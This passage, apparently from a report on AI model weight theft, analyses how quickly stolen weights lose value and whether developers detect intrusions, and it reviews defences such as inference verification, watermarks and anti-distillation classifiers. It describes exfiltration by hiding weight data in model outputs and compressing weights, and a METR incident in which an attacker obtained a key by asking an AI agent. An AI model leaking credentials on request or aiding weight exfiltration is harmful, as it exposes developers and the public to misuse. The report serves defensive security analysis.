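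The disagreement is partly about what counts as catching up. Epoch's four-month figure uses a lenient test, which counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if, given the uncertainty in the scores, there is a reasonable chance that it is better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch also reports that the average gap in scores was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

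The choice of tests matters at least as much. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which used some private tests, found it closer to GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, so private ones are probably the better guide. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often rely on outside companies to run open models, and some of those companies may run them badly.

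Developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so an intruder might be able to steal a model that the public has not yet seen. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's estimate of the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold models back for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same model well below the latest frontier models at cyberattacks. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Chinese lag could grow to nine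 months.

The Next Web (2026) cites a Stanford report that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7% by March 2026. This figure apparently comes from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. Arena's ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. The 39-point gap implies that people would choose the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons. That is a narrow lead among ordinary users, but the gap may be much wider on difficult tasks, such as the cyberattacks or research a thief might want help with.

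A lag of six to eight months is a reasonable estimate for general ability, with a somewhat shorter one possible for cyberattacks.

Models lose first place faster than this. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, but the 17 models that took the lead between then and June 2026 held it for a median of about seven weeks. On its own index, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six developers with a model scoring above 50 in mid-July, up from two in early June. A stolen copy stays useful for longer than seven weeks, however, because Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, and a model that has just lost first place to another closed model may still be far better than anything the thief could download.

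### Falling prices

The price of a given level of ability is also falling, but the available comparisons show different rates. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on cyber tasks that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, did about as well on AISI's shorter tests and cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, released four months apart, cost $15.17 and $6.12, a difference of only two and a half times.

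These figures partly reflect the difference between a company with high prices and one with low prices. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, the Chinese model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test.

Running a model of a given ability also takes less powerful hardware over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor trail the frontier by a year or less. A year after a theft, an amateur with a home computer may be able to run a model as capable as the stolen one.

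### Commercial, strategic and harmful value

How much these trends help the developer depends on why someone wants its model. A stolen copy can have commercial value because the thief can sell its services, strategic value because it reduces a rival's lead, or value to someone who wants to cause harm.

**Commercial value** probably fades fastest. After six months or so, a thief who sells access to a stolen model has to compete with open-weight models that any company can run. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Serving customers also takes a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing than the Chinese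 developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Many thieves could not build a large business on a stolen model before it went out of date.

**Strategic value** also fades as the victim releases better models, but a rival could do a lot in the meantime. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. On that view, a theft that temporarily erased a six-month lead would also remove six months in which American developers could have slowed down to work on safety. The harm from losing a lead is hard to estimate, because Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

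The lag could also change. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours cites estimates that China should be about 13 months behind on computing power alone, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing export controls and stopping distillation. If they succeed, a stolen model would stay ahead of a Chinese developer's own models for one or two years instead of about six months. That would make theft more attractive and greatly weaken the argument that stolen weights soon lose their value.

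**The ability to cause harm** does not fade when other models improve. A stolen model that can find a way into a hospital's network in 2026 will be just as capable in 2028, even if others have equally dangerous models by then.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before everyone has similar abilities without the same safeguards. Stealing a closed model brings the danger forward, because the thief doesn't have to wait for that time to pass.

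Defenders can use the time to fix old flaws, which makes a stolen model less useful for exploiting them. According to the journalists Ding and Anderson, Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. They also report that Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3.

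However, new software has new flaws, and even a fix can help an attacker. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. An old stolen model could do the same with future fixes. Defences against biological weapons might also take far longer to prepare than a software update.

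Open-weight models may catch up with a stolen model more slowly in dangerous abilities than in general ability. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba did not publish the weights of its latest flagship. The Chinese government has proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. These measures are imperfect, and hackers have already used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. But if the measures continue, a stolen model with all its abilities intact could remain more dangerous than any open-weight model long after such models have matched its general ability.

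The second chance is therefore mostly a chance to recover a commercial or strategic lead, and it does much less for outsiders.

### A theft on release day

Suppose a rival developer is six months behind and steals a model on the day of its release. Without the theft, both companies would progress at the same speed, so the rival would stay six months behind.

If the rival only runs the copy, it is level with the victim on the first day, then falls one month further behind each month as the victim keeps improving. After six months, the rival's own new model is as good as the copy, and the rival is six months behind again. It has used a better model for half a year but has gained nothing lasting.

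The rival might also use the copy to speed up its own research, for instance by having it write code and run experiments. If this makes the rival's research 25% faster for as long as the copy is better than its own models, those models reach the copy's level after 6 ÷ 1.25 = 4.8 months instead of six. The victim is 4.8 months ahead by then, so the theft has gained the rival 1.2 months, which it keeps if both companies go on at the same speed.

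| Months after the theft | Gap with no theft | Gap if the rival only runs the copy | Gap if the copy also speeds research by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 4.8 |

Under these assumptions, the lasting gap is the original gap divided by the rival's research speed. If the stolen model doubled that speed, the six-month gap would shrink to three months. If the rival stole the model two months before its release, it would start with a model eight months ahead of its own and could use it for longer.

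A rival could gain more by training the stolen model further, or by training its own models on the stolen model's full reasoning, which developers now hide from customers. It would then start from the victim's level, but a company with much less computing power would struggle to stay there. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and a capability gap caused by a shortage of processors would tend to reopen. For the same reason, the 1.2 months in the example might not last.

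#### How much AI speeds up research

There is no good evidence for any particular speed-up from AI. Epoch AI studied contributions to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, and found that the share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. Epoch regards this as a sign that AI was helping. Such days are still a small minority, so the fourfold increase does not mean total output quadrupled. Codex is also a single project, and writing more code for a product is different from finding a better way to train a model.

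Other evidence shows that models can do long pieces of software work, though not reliably. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test called MirrorCode, in which AI works alone for up to several weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch. The best model scored 56%. ChinaTalk argues that a model that codes on its own can help build its successor, because AI research is mostly software work. But researchers also have to run experiments, and a rival short of processors would still wait for the results. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI-assisted research will dramatically accelerate progress by 2030, but also that progress will slow or stay steady.

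Even a reliable measure of how much AI helps researchers would overstate what a thief gains. The rival in the example already speeds up its research with its own models, which are only six months behind, so it gains only the extra help that the better model provides. That extra help may be small if progress over the six months was ordinary, but large if the stolen model is the first that can do a new kind of work. Progress sometimes comes in jumps of this kind. AISI found that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began.

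### Four models to protect

A variation on the earlier worked example can show what a second chance is worth. Suppose that, instead of having one model to protect for 20 periods, the developer will produce four generations of model, each worth 50 and costing 5 to defend. There is still a 50% chance that a capable thief exists, and if so, each undefended generation has a 20% chance of being stolen.

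Defending every generation costs 4 × 5 = 20. Never defending has an expected cost of 0.5 × 4 × 0.2 × 50, which is also 20. The total value at stake is 200, as in the version with 20 possible losses of 10 each.

A developer that waits for the first theft before defending its later models pays nothing if there is no thief. If there is a thief, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so the expected loss is 29.5. Defending the generations that remain after the first theft, about one on average, adds 5.2, for a total of about 34.8. Since there is a 50% chance that there is no thief, the overall expected cost is 17.4.

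Waiting still results in the smallest overall loss, but its advantage is only 2.6, compared with 7.5 when there were 20 small losses. The first theft now takes a quarter of everything the developer has to protect and leaves fewer models that can benefit from the lesson. The advantage disappears if the loss from each theft exceeds about 59. A loss of 50 could easily reach that level if it included lasting harm to outsiders or the research that the copy makes possible.

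The second chance looks better if each model is more valuable than the last. If the four generations are worth 20, 40, 60 and 80, the loss from waiting is about 15.8, because the first model stolen is more likely to be one of the less valuable ones. This assumes that the thief strikes at random, but a thief might instead wait for the most valuable model.

The developer also has to finish its reforms before the next model is at risk. Some reforms are quick, but RAND estimates that the measures missing from SL5 might take about five years. A developer that produced a new generation every six months would go through ten in that time. The next model may also already be in training on the systems the thief has entered.

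The most serious problem is that an undiscovered intruder can take the next generation too. The figure of 17.4 assumes that the developer notices every theft in time to protect the next model, but intruders often go undetected for a long time. If the developer discovers each theft one generation late, the thief takes two models before the defence begins, unless the first was the last of the four, and the expected cost of waiting rises to about 28.4. If the developer never notices and the intruder takes every later model, the cost is about 41, twice that of defending from the start.

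If a developer discovers each theft either immediately or one model generation late, waiting is cheaper than defending from the start only when the developer discovers at least 76% of thefts before the next model is exposed.

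## Whether a developer would notice the theft

A developer has to discover a theft before it can learn from it. Discovery is one of the four conditions that the case for reactive spending depends on.

Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer has no loss to notice, whereas a cryptocurrency exchange can see that coins have left its wallets. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands money to unlock them, has to announce itself to collect. A state that wants the model for its own use will not announce the theft, because the developer would then close the route and the state might lose its chance to take the next model.

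The developer therefore has to rely on traces of the intrusion itself, such as an odd login or a burst of outgoing data.

### How long intruders stay hidden

The best-known figures for dwell time come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins for the victims. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 9 days when victims found the intruder themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them, according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026).

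Spies stay hidden much longer. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network, the average was 393 days.

| Intrusions investigated in 2025 | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| Victim detected the intruder | 9 days (median) |
| All cases | 14 days (median) |
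| Outsider notified the victim | 25 days (median) |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 days (median) |
| BRICKSTORM | 393 days (average) |

According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), BRICKSTORM malware is hard to find because attackers install it on network appliances, the devices that connect an organisation's computers to one another and to the internet. These devices have little storage and cannot run ordinary security software, so investigators find few traces on them. BRICKSTORM also often survives a restart and the victim's attempts to remove it.

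Even 14 days would be enough to copy a terabyte of weights at ten megabits per second. An intruder who stayed for 393 days could steal two generations of models from a developer that produced a new one every six months.

Long dwell times also make it harder to work out how the intruder got in. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so if they discover an intruder after 393 days, they have lost the records of the first ten months, including those of the break-in. Mandiant adds that some intruders delete logs or disguise their changes to files. The victim then knows that it was breached but not which weakness to fix, so it has to guess, in part, what to spend money on.

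#### Why the median understates the problem

These figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered. Suppose 100 intruders break in and their victims eventually discover 60. The median dwell time for those 60 is roughly that of the 30th-quickest discovery, while the median for all 100 is roughly that of the 50th. If victims discover fewer than half of the intruders, the typical intruder is never caught, however short the published median. A report on 2025 also leaves out anyone who broke in that year and is still inside.

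Ransomware pulls the median down further because the attackers reveal themselves. The attacker told the victim in 44% of ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all Mandiant's investigations. If only ransomware gangs announced themselves, these percentages imply that about a third of the cases were ransomware. Of the remaining victims, about 43% learned of the intrusion from an outsider. An outsider can often spot stolen records on sale or a known gang's servers, but has much less evidence to find when a state keeps a copy of the weights in its own data centre.

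The figures come from Mandiant's clients in more than 16 industries, so they are not a forecast for AI developers. A frontier developer probably watches its weights more closely than most companies watch their email. An intruder may also spend months looking around before copying anything, so a long dwell time does not always mean the theft itself was discovered late. Still, 122 days is a more relevant starting point than 14 for a developer worried about attacks by states.

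### The engineer who copied Google's secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent about a year copying confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* dates the copying from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 and says prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the files covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train and run large models. As far as the charges show, Ding took no weights, but like the intruder who reached OpenAI's internal discussions in 2023, he took knowledge that could help a rival.

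While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google ID card to make it look as if Ding were at the office.

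Prosecutors described in their March 2024 indictment how Google found out. In early December 2023, the company noticed Ding uploading more files and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. It searched his past network activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads. More than 19 months had passed since the first of those uploads and almost eight since the last.

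In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison on the remaining counts. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

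Google has some of the best security staff in the world, and the thief was not an expert spy. The thief appeared on a stage in Beijing, which a trained agent might have avoided. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the August ruling. At sentencing he called it systematic and brazen, but neither description suggests much skill at hiding.

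Weights would have been harder to take in the same way. The evidence at trial covered a little over 2,000 pages, a tiny amount of data compared with several terabytes of weights, and Ding's job gave him access to the documents. His case is better evidence that a developer's research ideas could be stolen unnoticed than that its model could be. It also shows the value of old records, because Google could reconstruct a year of uploads once it knew where to look, but would have found none of them with only 90 days of logs.

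### The stolen key at METR

METR, a research organisation, tests AI models, including some not yet released. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker had stolen one of its keys, the credentials that let a program use a developer's models. A researcher had been running AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, on a personal cloud server. The server required a Google login, but a flaw in an AI-written app silently switched the login off and left the server open to anyone for several days. The attacker got the key by asking one of the agents for it.

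Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run up about $600,000 in model usage, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR gives three reasons for not noticing. Its staff often run very large tests, so they were used to heavy usage and the error messages that come with it, many of which are false alarms. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the developer's system had rejected for exceeding its limits. And the developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no budget to run out and no way to set a limit on the key.

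The key gave access only to public models, so the attacker gained no weights and, METR believes, no sensitive information. But weight theft could go unnoticed for similar reasons. A developer's servers handle requests of every size all day, and copying a file does not add to anyone's bill. The attacker in the METR case also made no obvious effort to keep the activity small, whereas a careful thief would.

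In May METR had another lucky escape. Someone warned it that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for searching one of its databases. A bug in the tool could have let outsiders read unpublished test results, including some results from non-public models that staff had put in the database by mistake. METR took the tool offline when it first responded to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had probed the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data.

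METR learned of both the campaign and the bug from outsiders. It treated the March and May incidents as near misses and increased its security spending. It hired a security lead, moved its public applications onto separate systems and paid for more red-team exercises. Much of the new effort went into noticing attacks sooner. METR kept fuller logs, monitored for unusual use of keys, reduced false alarms and set spending alerts on the keys that allowed them. Conditions were good for learning from these breaches, since METR lost little and could see afterwards what the attackers had done.

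### What favours the defender

A thief who wants weights has to move far more data than Ding did. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) names two advantages for the defender: the weights are large, and the servers that run a model do predictable work, multiplying large tables of numbers and sending out text. The thief's main advantage is that customers make so many requests every day that the servers have to send a lot of data to strangers.

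A very fast theft might be over before anyone can react, but it is the easiest kind to notice. A theft that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to step in. One that takes months or years may escape notice, but the model could be out of date before the thief has all of it.

#### Checking the model's answers

Rinberg and colleagues concentrate on a thief who controls the server that runs the model and smuggles out the weights by hiding pieces of them in ordinary answers. Their defence relies on how a model chooses each token. The model calculates how likely every possible token is, then uses a random number to pick one. If the developer records the seed, the starting value that determines those random numbers, the developer can repeat the choices later and should get almost the same answer.

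The check has three steps:

1. The developer logs each request and answer, along with the seed.
2. A separate, isolated server takes a random sample of the logged answers and recalculates them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates answers containing tokens that the model would have been very unlikely to choose with that seed.

Repeated runs still differ slightly because of rounding in the arithmetic, but in the experiments this could change only about 2% of tokens. A thief who wants to avoid the check can hide data only in that variation.

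On a model with 30 billion parameters, the largest tested, the check cut the information a thief could smuggle out to less than 0.5%, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of tokens. This makes the theft more than 200 times slower. If a one-terabyte model sends out about a terabyte of answers a day, the theft would take over 200 days instead of about one. By then the model would probably have lost much of its commercial value, but it would still have its dangerous abilities.

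The check could also take fairly little computing, because reading a finished answer takes much less than writing one and the developer needs to check only a sample. Rinberg and colleagues give an example of a terabyte of text a day, split into 500 million messages of two kilobytes each. If 1% of the messages carried stolen data, re-running one message in 5,000 would catch about 1,000 of them each day.

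The result assumes that the intruder does not control the checking server, alter the logs or predict which answers the developer will sample. The check also covers only theft through the model's answers. It would miss an insider who carries out a storage drive or an intruder who copies the weights through an employee's laptop. Rinberg and colleagues say that their system detects theft rather than preventing it and cannot protect weights by itself. The largest model they tested was also much smaller than a frontier model.

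*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief could compress weights much further than developers usually do, which would make them quicker and easier to steal. The 200-day figure is therefore not a safe minimum.

Slowing a thief down also achieves little unless somebody is watching. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance, p, of detecting the thief each day. The chance that a theft lasting T days succeeds is

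(1 − p)^T

They assume that p is 0.1%, because a careful thief would try to keep it low. A 200-day theft would then have an 82% chance of success. If the developer raised the daily chance of detection to 1%, the thief's chance would fall to 13%. Brown and colleagues agree that anomalies are easier to spot on predictable servers, but warn that the demands on an AI server vary so much that a thief's activity could look normal. METR had the same problem with its stolen key.

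#### Tracing a stolen copy

A developer that misses the theft might still recognise its model later. Brown and colleagues tested forensic watermarks, which are tiny changes to the weights that record where a copy came from. Their watermark holds 128 bits, enough to identify the data centre or server and the exact time. They spread these bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer and added an error-correcting code, which recovers the bits even if some are damaged.

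Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one data-centre processor. The researchers then trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might to adapt it. Fewer than 3% of the watermark's bits came out wrong, but the code still recovered the whole message correctly. That was a small amount of training, and the researchers did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the watermark.

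If every server held a copy with a different watermark, the developer could learn which copy the thief took and roughly when. This would help it find the weakness even if the logs were gone. But someone has to examine the stolen weights first, which is likely after a public leak like those of Llama and Mistral, and possible if a criminal offers the weights for sale. A watermark gives no warning while a state keeps its stolen copy secret, although the developer most needs a warning in that case.

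### The cost of missed thefts

The earlier worked example with 20 periods assumed that the developer noticed every breach. The developer had a 50% chance of facing a thief, who succeeded in 20% of undefended periods, and defence cost 1 per period. When every breach caused a new loss of 10, waiting for the first breach before defending cost 12.5 on average, compared with 20 for defending from the start.

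Suppose instead that the developer has a 50% chance of noticing each breach and starts to defend only after noticing one. If there is a thief, the developer goes without a defence for 8.8 periods on average instead of 4.9. It loses 17.6 and then spends 11.2 on defence, for a total of 28.8. Because there is a 50% chance that there is no thief, the expected cost is half of this, about 14.4. If the developer never notices a breach, it never defends, and the expected cost is 20.

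| Share of breaches noticed | Average periods undefended, if there is a thief | Cost of waiting, loss of 10 per breach | Cost of waiting, loss of 20 per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 14.4 | 23.2 |
| 10% | 16.6 | 18.3 | 34.9 |
| None | 20 | 20 | 40 |

With losses of 10, waiting is better than defending from the start even if the developer notices only one breach in ten. With losses of 20, waiting is better only if the developer notices at least about 72% of breaches.

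The table assumes that the developer has an independent chance of noticing the thief at each breach. In practice, a thief who gets past the developer's monitoring once will probably do so again. If the developer always notices half of all thieves and never notices the other half, the cost of waiting, with losses of 10, rises from 14.4 to about 16.2.

Even a developer that prefers to wait therefore has a reason to pay for monitoring early. In the example with losses of 10, noticing every theft instead of none is worth 7.5, but only if the monitoring is in place before the first breach.

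When the first theft takes everything, discovering it afterwards does not reduce the loss. With a one-time loss of 200, waiting costs about 99 whether or not the developer ever finds out. Catching the thief during the copying does help, because the developer keeps its weights and learns that the thief exists. If an alarm stops half of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, and the developer defends fully after the first stopped attempt, waiting costs about 53. If the alarm stops 90%, the cost falls to about 16.7, less than the 20 for defending from the start.

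Under these assumptions, the developer can justify waiting if it stops at least 86% of thefts in progress, not counting the price of the alarm. Nobody has published evidence that a developer can do this against a capable state, and the espionage figures give little reason to assume it.

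## What AI developers did after their own incidents

No frontier developer has confirmed the theft of its closed weights, so we can't observe how one would respond. But developers' responses to smaller incidents give some idea of whether they wait for a damaging incident before spending on security. Meta responded to the Llama leak by publishing the weights of its next model. OpenAI and Anthropic are more useful cases because they make their money by selling access to closed models.

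### The intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. Two people familiar with the incident described it to The New York Times, whose report The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. The two said the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Nobody has reported the theft of any weights.

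Executives informed the board, and in April 2023 they told employees at an all-hands meeting. They did not tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement. They reasoned that the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security. The public learned of the intrusion on 4 July 2024.

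The executives may have been right that the intruder was a private individual, but they gave the FBI no chance to check. If a private individual could read OpenAI's research discussions, a foreign intelligence agency probably could too. Because OpenAI kept the incident to itself, other developers had no reason to check their own forums for the same weakness.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical work at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, took the threat from states more seriously. After the breach he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but that the real reason was political.

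An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report that the company fired him for allegedly leaking information to journalists. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the dispute may have made other employees more reluctant to complain about security. A developer depends on its employees to point out weaknesses that no attacker has used yet.

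#### Changes before the public knew

By July 2024 OpenAI had created a Safety and Security Committee. Its members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and had joined OpenAI's board. During 2024 OpenAI also limited knowledge of o1, a new model, to employees it had cleared for the project.

These measures are hard to connect to the intrusion. According to The Star, the committee's job is to explore how to handle the risks of future technologies. The restrictions on o1 are easier to connect, because the intruder had learned OpenAI's secrets from employees' conversations. But OpenAI has not said that the intrusion prompted them, and any company with a promising new method would want to hide it from rivals. Neither The Star nor Morris describes a repair to the messaging systems.

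Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said, without giving amounts, that the company had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT". If so, the spending began before this breach.

OpenAI may also have had less to lose at the time. In June 2024 The New York Times asked Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whether her company's latest technology could be hugely harmful if someone else owned it. She answered, "No, probably not." A limited response to a small theft was easier to defend in 2023 than it would be for a developer of 2026 models.

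### OpenAI's tighter security in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a rival model that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Six months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security, citing several unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises the changes:

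- employees could learn about a project only if OpenAI had cleared them for it, a practice known as tenting
- sensitive laboratories required fingerprint scans or other biometric checks
- internal systems had no internet connection unless someone approved one
- part of the company's infrastructure had no link to outside networks at all
- staff went through stricter vetting

OpenAI also hired Dane Stuckey, the former head of security at the software company Palantir, as its chief information security officer. The Decoder adds that data centres had stricter entry rules and that OpenAI kept systems offline by default to protect its weights.

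These measures made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, effects that would not appear in a security budget. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", although access later became more flexible.

Press accounts differ from OpenAI's on what prompted the security work. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that the work began in 2024 and accelerated after DeepSeek's release. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI insisted it was not responding to any specific breach. Both could be true, since a company can distil a model through the same public service other customers use, without breaking into anything.

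OpenAI added safeguards against distillation, but most of the measures described in the press, such as fingerprint scanners, protect against spies, disloyal employees and people who break into networks. If DeepSeek's release prompted these measures, it did so by showing OpenAI how much rivals wanted its technology, rather than by revealing a weakness to fix. Learning of this kind is looser than in Barth and colleagues' model, where the defender moves money to the route the attacker has just used. It may be more useful for protecting weights, because the developer can strengthen defences that no thief is known to have tested.

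### Distillation, a loss that developers could see

Developers were in a much better position to learn from distillation itself. A company has to send a model a huge number of requests to distil it, and the developer records them. The company has to do this again for each new model. Its imitation is incomplete, so the developer survives the loss. The developer can also change the rules of its service far faster than it can rebuild a data centre.

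In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it wanted to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for use in training |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision, and using tools and computers |
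| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, and using tools |

That averages only about 670 exchanges per account, so Anthropic would have learned little from examining accounts individually. It looked for signs of coordination, such as shared payment methods, or variations of one narrow prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

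Anthropic responded by improving detection, tightening checks on the types of account that distillers most often abused, and sharing more evidence with other companies. The campaigns continued. Just Security describes new accounts replacing banned ones within hours, and one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

#### The government's warning

By September 2026 the American government was treating distillation as a national problem. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and said that China's government probably knew about it. The agencies advised American developers to watch for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to share what they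 found. They also suggested subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

People also disagree about how much the Chinese developers gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the campaigns Anthropic described had a very mixed effect, and points out that nobody knows how much other use went untracked. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, says distillation can pass on selected skills but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do.

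#### Anthropic's second attempt

On 12 October Anthropic claimed that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%, as The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports. The safeguards concentrate on Claude's reasoning, the working that it writes out before answering, which is more valuable for training than the answer alone. They have three parts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*:

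- limits on moving reasoning data from one account to another
- a two-stage classifier, or automatic filter, that blocks attempts to extract reasoning
- bans, usage limits and charges for blocked requests, aimed at persistent offenders

Anthropic said the classifier's false-positive rate was less than 0.1%. At that rate, if ordinary customers made ten million requests a day, the classifier would wrongly block fewer than 10,000 of them. The company also said it had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

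Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the 90% to 99% figure, and it can include only distillation that the company recognises. Suppose distillers took 100 units of data before the change and Anthropic recognised all of it. If they now take one unit that it recognises and 20 that it doesn't, Anthropic would measure a 99% fall, but the real fall would be 79%, which is still a large improvement.

#### The move to OpenAI

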